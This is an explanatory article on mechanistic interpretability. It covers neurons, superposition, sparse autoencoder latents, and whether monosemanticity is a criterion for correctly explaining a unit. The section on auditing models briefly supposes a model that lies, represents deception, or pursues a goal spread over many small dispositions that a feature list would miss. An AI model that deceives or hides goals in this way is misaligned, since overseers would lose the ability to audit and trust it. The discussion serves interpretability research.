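# Monosemanticity as a criterion for a correctly interpreted neural unit

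## What a neural unit is and what it means to explain one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. Much of the work consists of picking out one internal variable and describing in words what it tracks. Researchers call a variable monosemantic if it tracks a single concept, such as text in Arabic script, and polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Many of them also treat monosemanticity as the sign that they have interpreted a variable correctly. But monosemanticity is a property of the variable and correctness is a property of its description, so either can hold without the other.

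### Neurons and their activations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, and its basic element is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. For inputs $h_1, \dots, h_d$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$, a bias $b$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$, its output is

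$$a = \sigma(w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_d h_d + b).$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The number $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input, and a neuron with a ReLU fires when its activation is above zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. On the inputs 1 and 0.5, the total is 1, so the neuron fires with an activation of 1. On the inputs 0.5 and 1, the total is −0.5, so the activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the whole network does its task well. Nobody assigns a meaning to any neuron during training, so researchers have to discover afterwards what each one responds to.

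A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation at each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the neurons are in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write such a block as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Each row of the matrix $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The matching column of $W_2$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the model's running state, in proportion to its activation. To understand a neuron, we therefore need to know which inputs make it fire and what its firing changes later in the model. Attention modules carry information between tokens, so a neuron's activation at one token can depend on the tokens before it.

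*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the unit to be explained as anything in the network that yields a single number for each input. This includes neurons, channels of image networks, directions in activation space, and the latents of sparse autoencoders. Work on monosemanticity is mostly about neurons and latents.

### Finding a description and testing it

To explain a unit, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the network, records the unit's activation at every token, and reads the passages where the activation is highest, looking for what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives two easy examples. A unit that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to track mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to track misspellings.

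At this stage the description is a guess based on a few dozen passages, and it may fit them by accident, so the researcher tests it on new inputs. A person, or more often a language model, reads the description and new passages and predicts where the unit fires. The researcher then compares these predictions with the recorded activations. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the test passages be different from those used to write the description. The mix of test passages also matters. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if a unit fires on about 0.01% of tokens, a random sample may contain no firing at all. The test then cannot show whether the description picks out the right inputs.

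The most useful passages for testing an explanation closely resemble those that activate the unit but don't activate it themselves. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every occurrence of "stop" still scored highly. It fits all the top-activating passages, so only passages that use "stop" in other ways can show that it is too broad.

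Explaining units by hand is slow. According to Kim and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder usually has 16,384 to 262,144 latents, and earlier studies typically inspected around a hundred of them. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though GPT-4 scored those for over 1,000 neurons as accounting for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

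Later systems make more than one guess. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations for a latent and revises them as it tests them on the autoencoder itself. A workflow in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) generates 24 test inputs by default, including borderline cases and inputs designed to disprove the current guess, and aims for 80% accuracy. An agent that can write its own test sentences has a good chance of catching the "stop" mistake, because it doesn't depend on a sample of text containing the right counterexample.

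### Why a neuron may respond to unrelated things

When researchers apply this routine to neurons, the top passages often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. It also mentions a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

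One proposed reason is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, and a layer of two neurons has two dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the phenomenon its name and studied it in small networks trained on artificial data. For a picture, take an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through, with three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, one for each feature. Call the features dogs, rain and tax law. If only dogs are present, at strength 1, then measuring the layer's state along the three arrows gives 1 for dogs and −½ for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the two false readings into zero. The network has stored three features in two dimensions and can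 read each one back exactly. The price comes when all three are present equally. The arrows then cancel, and the layer looks just as it does when nothing is present. If features are rare they seldom coincide, and the network rarely pays. Now let the horizontal and vertical axes of the plane be the two neurons, and point the arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature on its own then gives these values, before any nonlinearity:

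| Feature present | Neuron 1 (horizontal) | Neuron 2 (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −1 | 0 |
| Tax law | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for inputs about dogs and inputs about tax law. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it most would find a mixture of the two, although the layer as a whole represents them differently.

Barez and colleagues caution that a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which a layer of two neurons represents two features at right angles to each other, with both feature directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, add that noise during training may spread a feature over several neurons.

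Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

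### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If the neurons are the wrong place to look, other directions in the same layer may be better, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool for finding them. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Let $x$ be the list of a layer's activations at one token. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers,

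$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are biases, and each index $i$ stands for one latent. Like a neuron, a latent has an activation, $f_i(x)$, which the encoder computes as a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is a fixed vector of the same length as $x$. The latents form a learned parts list for the layer. Each decoder direction is a part, and the encoder sets how much of that part goes into the sum at a given token.

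Training minimises a loss with two terms,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second grows with the total activity of the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The result is a long list of latents, of which typically under 1% are active on any one input, according to Kim and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues trained 4,096 latents on a layer of 512 neurons in their main run. Gao and colleagues replaced the second term with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and trained 16 million latents on GPT-4.

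Neither term of the loss refers to concepts or to words. Sparsity encourages latents that track one thing each, and many of them do seem to, but nothing in the training guarantees it. Nor does a latent arrive with a label. Researchers explain it by the same routine of top passages and fresh tests that they use for neurons. (Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between a unit of the autoencoder and a property that the original network represents.)

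### The unit and its explanation

A concept here is a property that inputs can share. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. By this definition, "financial institution" is a concept, but the word "bank" is not, because it can also mean the side of a river. Their definition doesn't require a concept to have a human name, and OpenAI likewise allowed that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. Most research, however, looks for human concepts, which people can readily name or recognise.

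An explanation is a statement, usually in words, of what a unit responds to or does. Oikarinen and colleagues say that an explanation of what a unit responds to should be a human-readable approximation of the function from inputs to activations, so that a reader can tell which inputs give a high activation and which do not. In one test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) use a stricter standard, reading an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. They found high error rates even among the most confident of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Few explanations of real units would meet this standard without exception, so "true" usually means accurate to some tolerance.

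Explanations of the same neuron can be too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The explanation "dog" leaves out the cat, and "animal" wrongly includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Pet" matches the neuron's response to all six pictures.

Monosemanticity is a property of a unit, while correctness is a property of an explanation. Whether a unit tracks one concept depends on the network and the inputs it receives, not on what anyone writes about the unit. Whether an explanation is true depends on both the unit and what the explanation says, so one unit can have a true explanation and any number of false ones. If an explanation names exactly one concept and is true in the all-and-only sense, the unit is monosemantic. But a monosemantic unit can have a false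 explanation, and a true explanation can name several concepts.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a false explanation of a unit that appears to be monosemantic. An earlier method had explained one latent as tracking third-person singular verbs, which was plausible, but texts written to match that label did not make the latent fire. The trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to that description drove the latent above the highest activation listed for it on Neuronpedia, a public site that catalogues latents. These texts show that the trigger is enough to make the latent fire. They don't show whether anything else does, but the earlier label was still wrong. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues found could be mislabelled more subtly. It also fires on Farsi and Urdu, so "the Arabic language" would be a false explanation of it, even though Arabic script is a single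 concept.

Zhang and Wang imagine the opposite case, a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. It is plainly polysemantic, but the explanation "fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles" is true of it, with nothing missing or extra. It is harder to know that the list is complete for a real unit. The four-part description of the neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would be true only if those four kinds of text account for all of its firing, and someone reading its top passages can easily miss a fifth.

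In *FADE*, a framework for evaluating explanations, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) explicitly allow a unit to encode several unrelated topics, as long as its description covers all of them. One description they examined captured a unit's main concept but missed unrelated text on which the unit also fired strongly. A longer description could cover that text too, without any change to the unit.

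## The demand that each unit track one concept

### From mixed neurons to monosemantic latents

The demand grew out of a problem with image models. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to see what makes a neuron fire by starting with an image of random noise and changing it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. A single image can miss some of what the neuron responds to, so the method also generates several at once and pushes them to differ. In GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, the images for one neuron showed different kinds of balls, while those for another showed cats, foxes and cars. The article describes the second neuron as a hint that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

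Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, re-examined the same neuron and ruled out a hidden similarity between cats and cars. The images that excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called the neuron polysemantic and contrasted it with a "pure" feature, which responds to only one latent variable. (A latent variable here is an underlying property of the input, not a latent of a sparse autoencoder.) They wanted to explain networks as circuits, which are groups of features joined by weights, and mixed neurons made the weights hard to interpret.

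By 2022, monosemanticity had become an ideal. *Toy Models of Superposition* opens with an imaginary image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. It describes this arrangement as convenient but not typical, and notes that such neurons seem rare in large language models. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) wrote that such neurons are desirable because researchers can understand them cleanly. They found that they could make toy networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, by changing which solution training reached.

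Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models with monosemantic neurons and gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, which rules out superposition, neurons remained polysemantic. So they searched the activations of an unmodified language model for "a more monosemantic unit of analysis", which they found in the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

When the unit is an autoencoder latent rather than a neuron, polysemanticity may be a fault of the autoencoder rather than a property of the network. This fault seems to be common. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, report that autoencoders that reconstruct accurately with few latents often fail to be monosemantic. Because standard training does not guarantee monosemantic latents, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, propose a training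 objective that rewards monosemanticity directly.

### One concept per unit and one unit per concept

Definitions of "monosemantic" are similar but do not all set the same condition. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, calls a neuron monosemantic if a single feature determines whether it activates strongly. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes the ideal as one in which each component corresponds to a single concept. Both definitions limit each unit to one concept. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) says that monosemantic neurons have a one-to-one correlation with their input features. Taken literally, this also limits each concept to one unit.

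Zhang and Wang distinguish the two limits. They ask what counts as a good match between a set of concepts and a set of units. Their answer is easiest to see in a grid with a row for each concept, a column for each unit, and a tick wherever a unit tracks a concept.

| Condition | What it means in the grid | Zhang and Wang's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| One concept per unit | No column has two ticks | Monosemanticity |
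| One unit per concept | No row has two ticks | Non-redundancy |
| Every concept has a unit | Every row has a tick | Completeness |
| Every unit has a concept | Every column has a tick | No dead units |

A researcher can check a column by studying one unit, but has to look at every unit to check a row. Monosemanticity can therefore be a property of a single unit, unlike non-redundancy. If two latents both fire only on Arabic script, each is monosemantic but the set is redundant. If the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles is the only one that tracks either concept, each concept's row has one tick, so neither is duplicated even though the latent is polysemantic.

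The conditions also conflict when the number of concepts differs from the number of units. With four concepts and three units, either some concept has no unit or some unit tracks two concepts. With four concepts and five units, at least one unit is idle or a duplicate. The number of concepts depends on how finely one divides them, so an autoencoder may have too many latents for one purpose and too few for another.

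Some concepts have no single unit that tracks them. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares a network's units with sememes, the small components of meaning into which linguists break down words. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, a sememe corresponded to a combination of several units. Each of those units could still be monosemantic at some finer grain, even though none of them tracks the sememe alone.

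It can also be unclear whether two units are duplicates. Zhang and Wang examined two latents in a sparse autoencoder for a small model, Pythia-160M. One fires on the definite article and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, but fired together only 7 times. Yet the latents' decoder directions are similar, and adding either direction to the model's state where neither latent was active raised the score of "aim" as the next word by nearly the same amount (0.56 and 0.61 on average). The latents therefore track two concepts if we go by what makes them fire, but look like two copies of one unit if we go by their effect on the output.

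### Five readings of "monosemantic"

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that monosemanticity is underspecified as a target. It finds five criteria in use: the unit fires on coherent inputs, it reliably detects a concept, a short description covers its behaviour, it has a single causal role in the network, or nobody can split it into smaller parts. It argues that a unit can meet one criterion and fail another, and examples aren't hard to find.

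A unit can have coherent inputs and still be a poor detector of the concept they share. Zhang and Wang imagine an autoencoder that learns several latents for colour, each tied to some unrelated context, so that one of them fires on colour only where the text also uses gendered language. Its inputs look coherent because they all involve colour, but it misses colour everywhere else. Coherence also depends on how far down the list of activations one reads. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, many neurons had one main feature that accounted for nearly all of their largest activations, while their weaker activations came from a mix of several features. Someone who read only the top inputs would have judged these neurons coherent.

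A unit can be a reliable detector without being a variable that the network uses. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image model with a dog-head neuron. The layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A simple classifier trained on that earlier layer will find a direction that detects dogs, but the network has not yet computed "dog head" there. The direction is a weighted sum of other variables, so it fails the test of a single causal role, and splitting it into snout, fur and eyes gives a better explanation.

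A short description is even easier to find. "Cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars" is nine words long and describes the neuron from *Zoom In* well, yet the inputs are not coherent. The length of a description also depends on which words people have. Some neurons fire when one side of an image patch has a fine pattern and the other a coarse one, which helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by these neurons, then named them high-low frequency detectors, which shortened the description without changing the neurons.

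The best example of a unit with a single causal role comes from *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Many computer programs repeat a step and use a variable to count the repetitions. If a network had such a counter, it would do one job, but it would not correspond to anything in the input or the output. The texts that activate it most might have nothing in common, and no short description of them would be accurate. The point holds even if nobody has found such a unit, because it requires only that a network could contain one.

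A unit can also meet the last criterion, that no further split helps, without matching a human category. *Representational Atoms* points out that a structurally well-defined unit may still encode a distinction that people do not make, and there may be no short way to describe it. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, the paper's measure of how stable units are had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their monosemanticity, which is strong but leaves room for exceptions.

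A unit can also fail only the last criterion. Smith imagines a network that stores colour and shape separately, with three features for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with plenty of latents might instead learn nine features, one for each combination. Its "red circle" latent would fire on coherent inputs, detect red circles reliably and have a two-word description, but it would still be the wrong unit because the network handles red and circle separately.

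*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* does not treat the five criteria as rivals. It gives them three roles. Some are evidence that a unit is monosemantic, though never conclusive. Others are properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Only two are constitutive, meaning that they are what being monosemantic consists in:

1. The unit corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation.
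2. Splitting it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen grain.

Coherent inputs and reliable detection are most naturally treated as evidence that a unit has been interpreted correctly, since both can hold by accident. A short description more obviously helps the reader.

This sorting differs from the everyday use of the word. The repetition counter is monosemantic even if nobody could guess what it does from the inputs, while the dog direction in the earlier layer is not, however accurate it is. Neither constitutive criterion refers to human concepts, so human interests matter only in choosing the grain. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way, which the network builds by detecting left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combining them. Splitting this neuron by direction may add little to an account of how the network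 recognises dogs, but the split explains how it handles changes of pose. On this account, the same neuron can be monosemantic for one question and not for the other.

The disadvantage of the constitutive criteria is that they are harder to check than the rest. Reading the passages that activate a unit most strongly can show whether those passages are coherent, but testing whether the unit is one causal variable requires changing its activation and observing the effects later in the network.

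### The argument from attribution

Why insist on one concept per unit at all? The main argument concerns attribution, the practice of dividing the credit for an output among the units that contributed to it. In the simplest case, a unit's contribution to a later unit is its activation times the weight between them. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1. The argument then goes as follows:

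1. To explain why a model produced an output, researchers attribute the output to particular units.
2. An attribution is only a number. It becomes a reason when someone adds what the unit stands for.
3. If a unit stands for several concepts, its activation does not reveal which of them was present, and neither does the attribution.
4. So attributions give clear reasons only if each unit stands for at most one concept.

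Zhang and Wang illustrate the third premise with words instead of neurons. Suppose a model completes the syllogism "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", and an attribution method credits the token "Socrates". The model may have responded to the word itself, to the fact that it names a person, to its place as the subject of a premise, to the pattern of the syllogism, or just to the capital letter. These are different kinds of explanation, and the attribution fits all of them. Image patches are less ambiguous. If a patch shows a dog's ear, the model may have responded to the ear's shape, colour or texture, but these are few and closely related.

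However, the third premise is too strong for many individual cases. If the cat-and-car neuron fires on a photograph of a car park with no cats in it, it is clearly not responding to a cat. Olah and colleagues accept that researchers can list the cases in which a polysemantic neuron fires and reason about its circuits to some extent. The ambiguity is serious when an input contains both concepts, or when the concept is not visible in the input, as with the syllogism.

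It is also serious when there is no input to look at, because a researcher is reading the network's weights. Olah and colleagues give the example of two connected neurons with five meanings each. Suppose that feature $i$, on its own, gives the first neuron an activation of $p_i$, and that later layers take the second neuron's activation as evidence for feature $j$ with strength $q_j$. If the weight between the neurons is $w$, and we ignore the nonlinearity, the effective connection between the two features is

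$$c_{ij} = p_i \, w \, q_j.$$

There are five choices of $i$ and five of $j$, so 25 connections, and all of them contain the same $w$. Suppose the first neuron responds to wheels, cat legs and three other things, and the second to cars, poetry and three others. If training raises $w$ because wheels are good evidence of cars, it also strengthens the connection from cat legs to poetry, along with the other 23. A researcher who finds that $w$ is 0.8 cannot tell which of the 25 the network relies on and which are side effects that it has to cancel elsewhere. With ten monosemantic neurons, five in each layer, the 25 connections would have 25 separate weights. Most could be zero, and each could be interpreted separately. The problem multiplies along a path, since three neurons in a row that each respond to five features have only two weights between them but 125 possible chains of features.

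The argument therefore gives a good reason to prefer monosemantic units, especially for reading weights. It does not show that an explanation of a mixed unit must be false, and it does not require one unit per concept. If two latents both track Arabic script, attributing an effect to either is unambiguous, although anyone who looks at only one will underestimate how much the script mattered. The colour latents cause more trouble because each is tied to its own context. A researcher who attributes an effect to one of them may conclude that the model's output depended on colour in gendered language when it depended only on colour.

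### The hope of auditing a model by listing its features

The other argument for the demand is more ambitious. Bricken and colleagues observe that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the network. A hundred units that are each either on or off have $2^{100}$ joint states, over $10^{30}$, which is too many for anyone to inspect. But if the state breaks down into a hundred independent parts that researchers can understand separately, they only have to explain those parts.

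This could matter for safety. Machine-learning tests usually measure a model's average performance over some set of inputs, but Olah wants to establish claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover every input, including ones nobody has tried. A complete list of features might make that possible, since one could make a statement about each feature. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

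*Toy Models of Superposition* expresses the same hope, but warns that it would be strange for a list of a model's features to include none for deception, because a model that represents the world well has to represent deception too. A useful audit would instead show that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. That requires knowing what each feature does as well as what activates it.

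An audit needs monosemantic units because if a latent tracks both cookery and fraud, and its label mentions only cookery, the auditor will overlook the fraud. But it needs completeness just as much. Even a list of a million perfectly monosemantic latents can miss a dangerous concept if that concept is in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The missing concept would be an empty row in the grid, which the one-concept-per-unit condition can't rule out because it applies only to the columns.

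Smith objects to the hope itself, which he says rests on a "monosemanticity assumption" that every variable the network represents has a single meaning in a good description of the model, and that people can interpret that meaning in isolation. The assumption does not follow from superposition, or from the idea that networks represent variables as directions. A network could store all its variables as directions in superposition, and many of them might still make no sense to a person who looked at them one at a time. The repetition counter would be an example, because understanding it would require understanding the procedure it counts for.

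While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. An auditor working from a list of top passages would have written the narrower label and missed the latents' role in the relative-clause circuit. Smith concludes, borrowing from Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that there is no reason to expect this use to be the same everywhere.

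Another worry is that some of what a system knows may not be stored in any variable. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. Some variable presumably records the choice, but the reasons may not be recorded anywhere in the system. If a language model similarly pursued a goal through many small dispositions, a complete and correctly labelled list of its features could still not include the goal.

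Only some of these examples count against the demand for monosemantic units. The counter and the noun latents are a problem for labels based on inputs, but the counter counts as monosemantic on the causal reading. The chess example is a problem for any list of units, however the auditor labels them. Smith works on sparse autoencoders and still thinks they are useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour. One well-understood latent is enough for that, but guaranteeing that the behaviour is absent requires every assumption in the chain to hold.

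## Units that respond to several unrelated things

The best-known polysemantic unit is a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in ResNet50, another network that classifies photographs, that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and a second that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The usual example from language models is a neuron described by Bricken and colleagues that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

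These neurons are polysemantic because the concepts they respond to are unrelated. Olah and colleagues ruled out a feature shared by cats and cars, and it is hard to think of anything that the four kinds of text share and most other text lacks. But a unit can be monosemantic even if the list of inputs it responds to is varied, or polysemantic even if the list is uniform.

### Several looks of one concept

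A unit can respond to inputs that look nothing alike and still track one concept. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call such units multifaceted. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Neurons usually have no assigned meaning, but training ties each of this network's output neurons to a named class. The "grocery store" neuron has to fire on rows of apples, a cashier, and the shop front seen from the car park.

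When a computer generates an image to excite a neuron that responds to several views of one kind of object, the result tends to jumble the views together. Nguyen and colleagues therefore sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of each class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started generating from each average in turn. For the bell pepper neuron, this produced separate images of a single red pepper on a white background, a group of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. These images all show bell peppers, so one concept covers them, unlike images of lipstick and wild boars.

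Hidden neurons are harder to classify because they have no official label. Visualizations of one neuron, two layers before the output, looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may track "something underwater", which would make it multifaceted, but they could not rule out that it is a true mixture. Two further methods did not settle the question. One test would be to show the network photographs of an empty reef and of a turtle on a beach. If the neuron tracks underwater scenes, it should respond only to the reef.

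### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons whose firing depends on a combination of task variables. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare it with polysemanticity and report the claim that when neurons mix variables nonlinearly, the population's activity becomes higher-dimensional, more flexible and more expressive.

A small example shows why. An animal sees a light that is red or green and hears a tone that is high or low. It must press a lever if the light is red and the tone low, or if the light is green and the tone high. Let $A$ be 1 for red and 0 for green, and let $B$ be 1 for high and 0 for low. The animal should press when exactly one of them is 1. If one neuron tracks $A$ and another tracks $B$, no weighted sum of the two with a threshold gives the right answer in all four cases. Now add a third neuron that fires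 only when the light is red and the tone is high, so that its activation is $AB$. The sum

$$A + B - 2AB$$

is 1 when the animal should press and 0 when it should not. The third neuron moves the four cases from the corners of a flat square into three dimensions, where a plane can separate them. A neuron that simply added $A$ and $B$ would not help, since later neurons can do that addition themselves.

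The third neuron has mixed selectivity, but it is not polysemantic in the way the cat-and-car neuron is. It fires only when a red light and a high tone occur together, so a single description covers all of its firings, whereas the cat-and-car neuron fires on either a cat or a car. Some neurons with mixed selectivity may also be polysemantic, but the benefit in this example comes from the combination, so it is not a reason to expect neurons that respond to either cats or cars.

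### Ambiguous words

The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. If a neuron fires on both, standard measures count two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, suspected that many such neurons simply respond to the word. They took 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word. They then compared neuron activations on pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. The ranking was as follows:

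| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Most similar | Second |
| Different word | Third | Least similar |

This order held in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only a meaning. The gap was smaller in the later layers of GPT-2.

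Among pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word, so a large part of the apparent polysemanticity in this test came from spelling. The figure describes pairs of inputs rather than neurons, and it doesn't generalize to ordinary text because the test used only ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted the scores of neurons that detect particular words, only 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the flag, averaged across layers. They regard this as a lower bound, but many flagged neurons remain that ambiguous words may not explain.

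Sparse autoencoders did not remove the effect. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both senses, and an autoencoder with four times as many latents did no better. Ait Hou and Hwa call such latents monosemantic for a word form rather than for a concept. This description is reasonable for a latent that fires only on "bank", but poor for one of their own examples, which fires on 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and on 47.5% of all inputs. That latent counts as insensitive to word senses because its activation is similar for both senses of a word, but it fires on too many inputs to be a detector of any particular word.

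### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but there are other ways to get a polysemantic neuron.

One is the rotation described earlier, in which two features don't overlap but lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. If the features are dogs, with strength $d$, and tax law, with strength $t$, the neurons have these values before any nonlinearity:

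$$n_1 = \frac{d + t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{d - t}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Neuron 1 has a value of 0.71 when either feature is present alone at strength 1, so it responds equally to dogs and tax law. Yet the layer has lost nothing, because

$$d = \frac{n_1 + n_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A layer can store the same information along many different sets of axes, and if the next weights undo the rotation, the network behaves exactly as before. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity as a consequence of this freedom. The nonlinear function restricts the freedom somewhat. With a ReLU and axes rotated by 45 degrees, dogs and tax law together, each at strength 1, give activations of 1.41 and 0, the same as tax law alone at strength 2. Training therefore favors aligning features with neurons, but only weakly when the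 features rarely occur together, as with dogs and tax law.

Some computations also call for units that mix their inputs. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x + y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x - y)^2,$$

with some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. If $x$ is a price and $y$ is a quantity, a neuron for the sum fires on high prices and also on large quantities. It looks polysemantic to anyone who varies one input at a time, but it has a clear job, and two quantities fit into two dimensions without superposition.

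Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues on models with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. The random initial weights may lead two features to share a neuron, and noise or a penalty on activity can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

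The remedy for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things depends on the cause. If the features are at right angles to each other, a researcher can separate them by choosing new axes, without needing more axes than the layer has dimensions. If there are more features than dimensions, no such set of axes exists, which is why sparse autoencoders learn more directions than the layer has dimensions. A list of the inputs that activate a neuron can't show which case applies.

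### The same unit on different datasets

A polysemantic unit can also look monosemantic. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied a 2018 language model that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a convincing label that was wrong for the other two.

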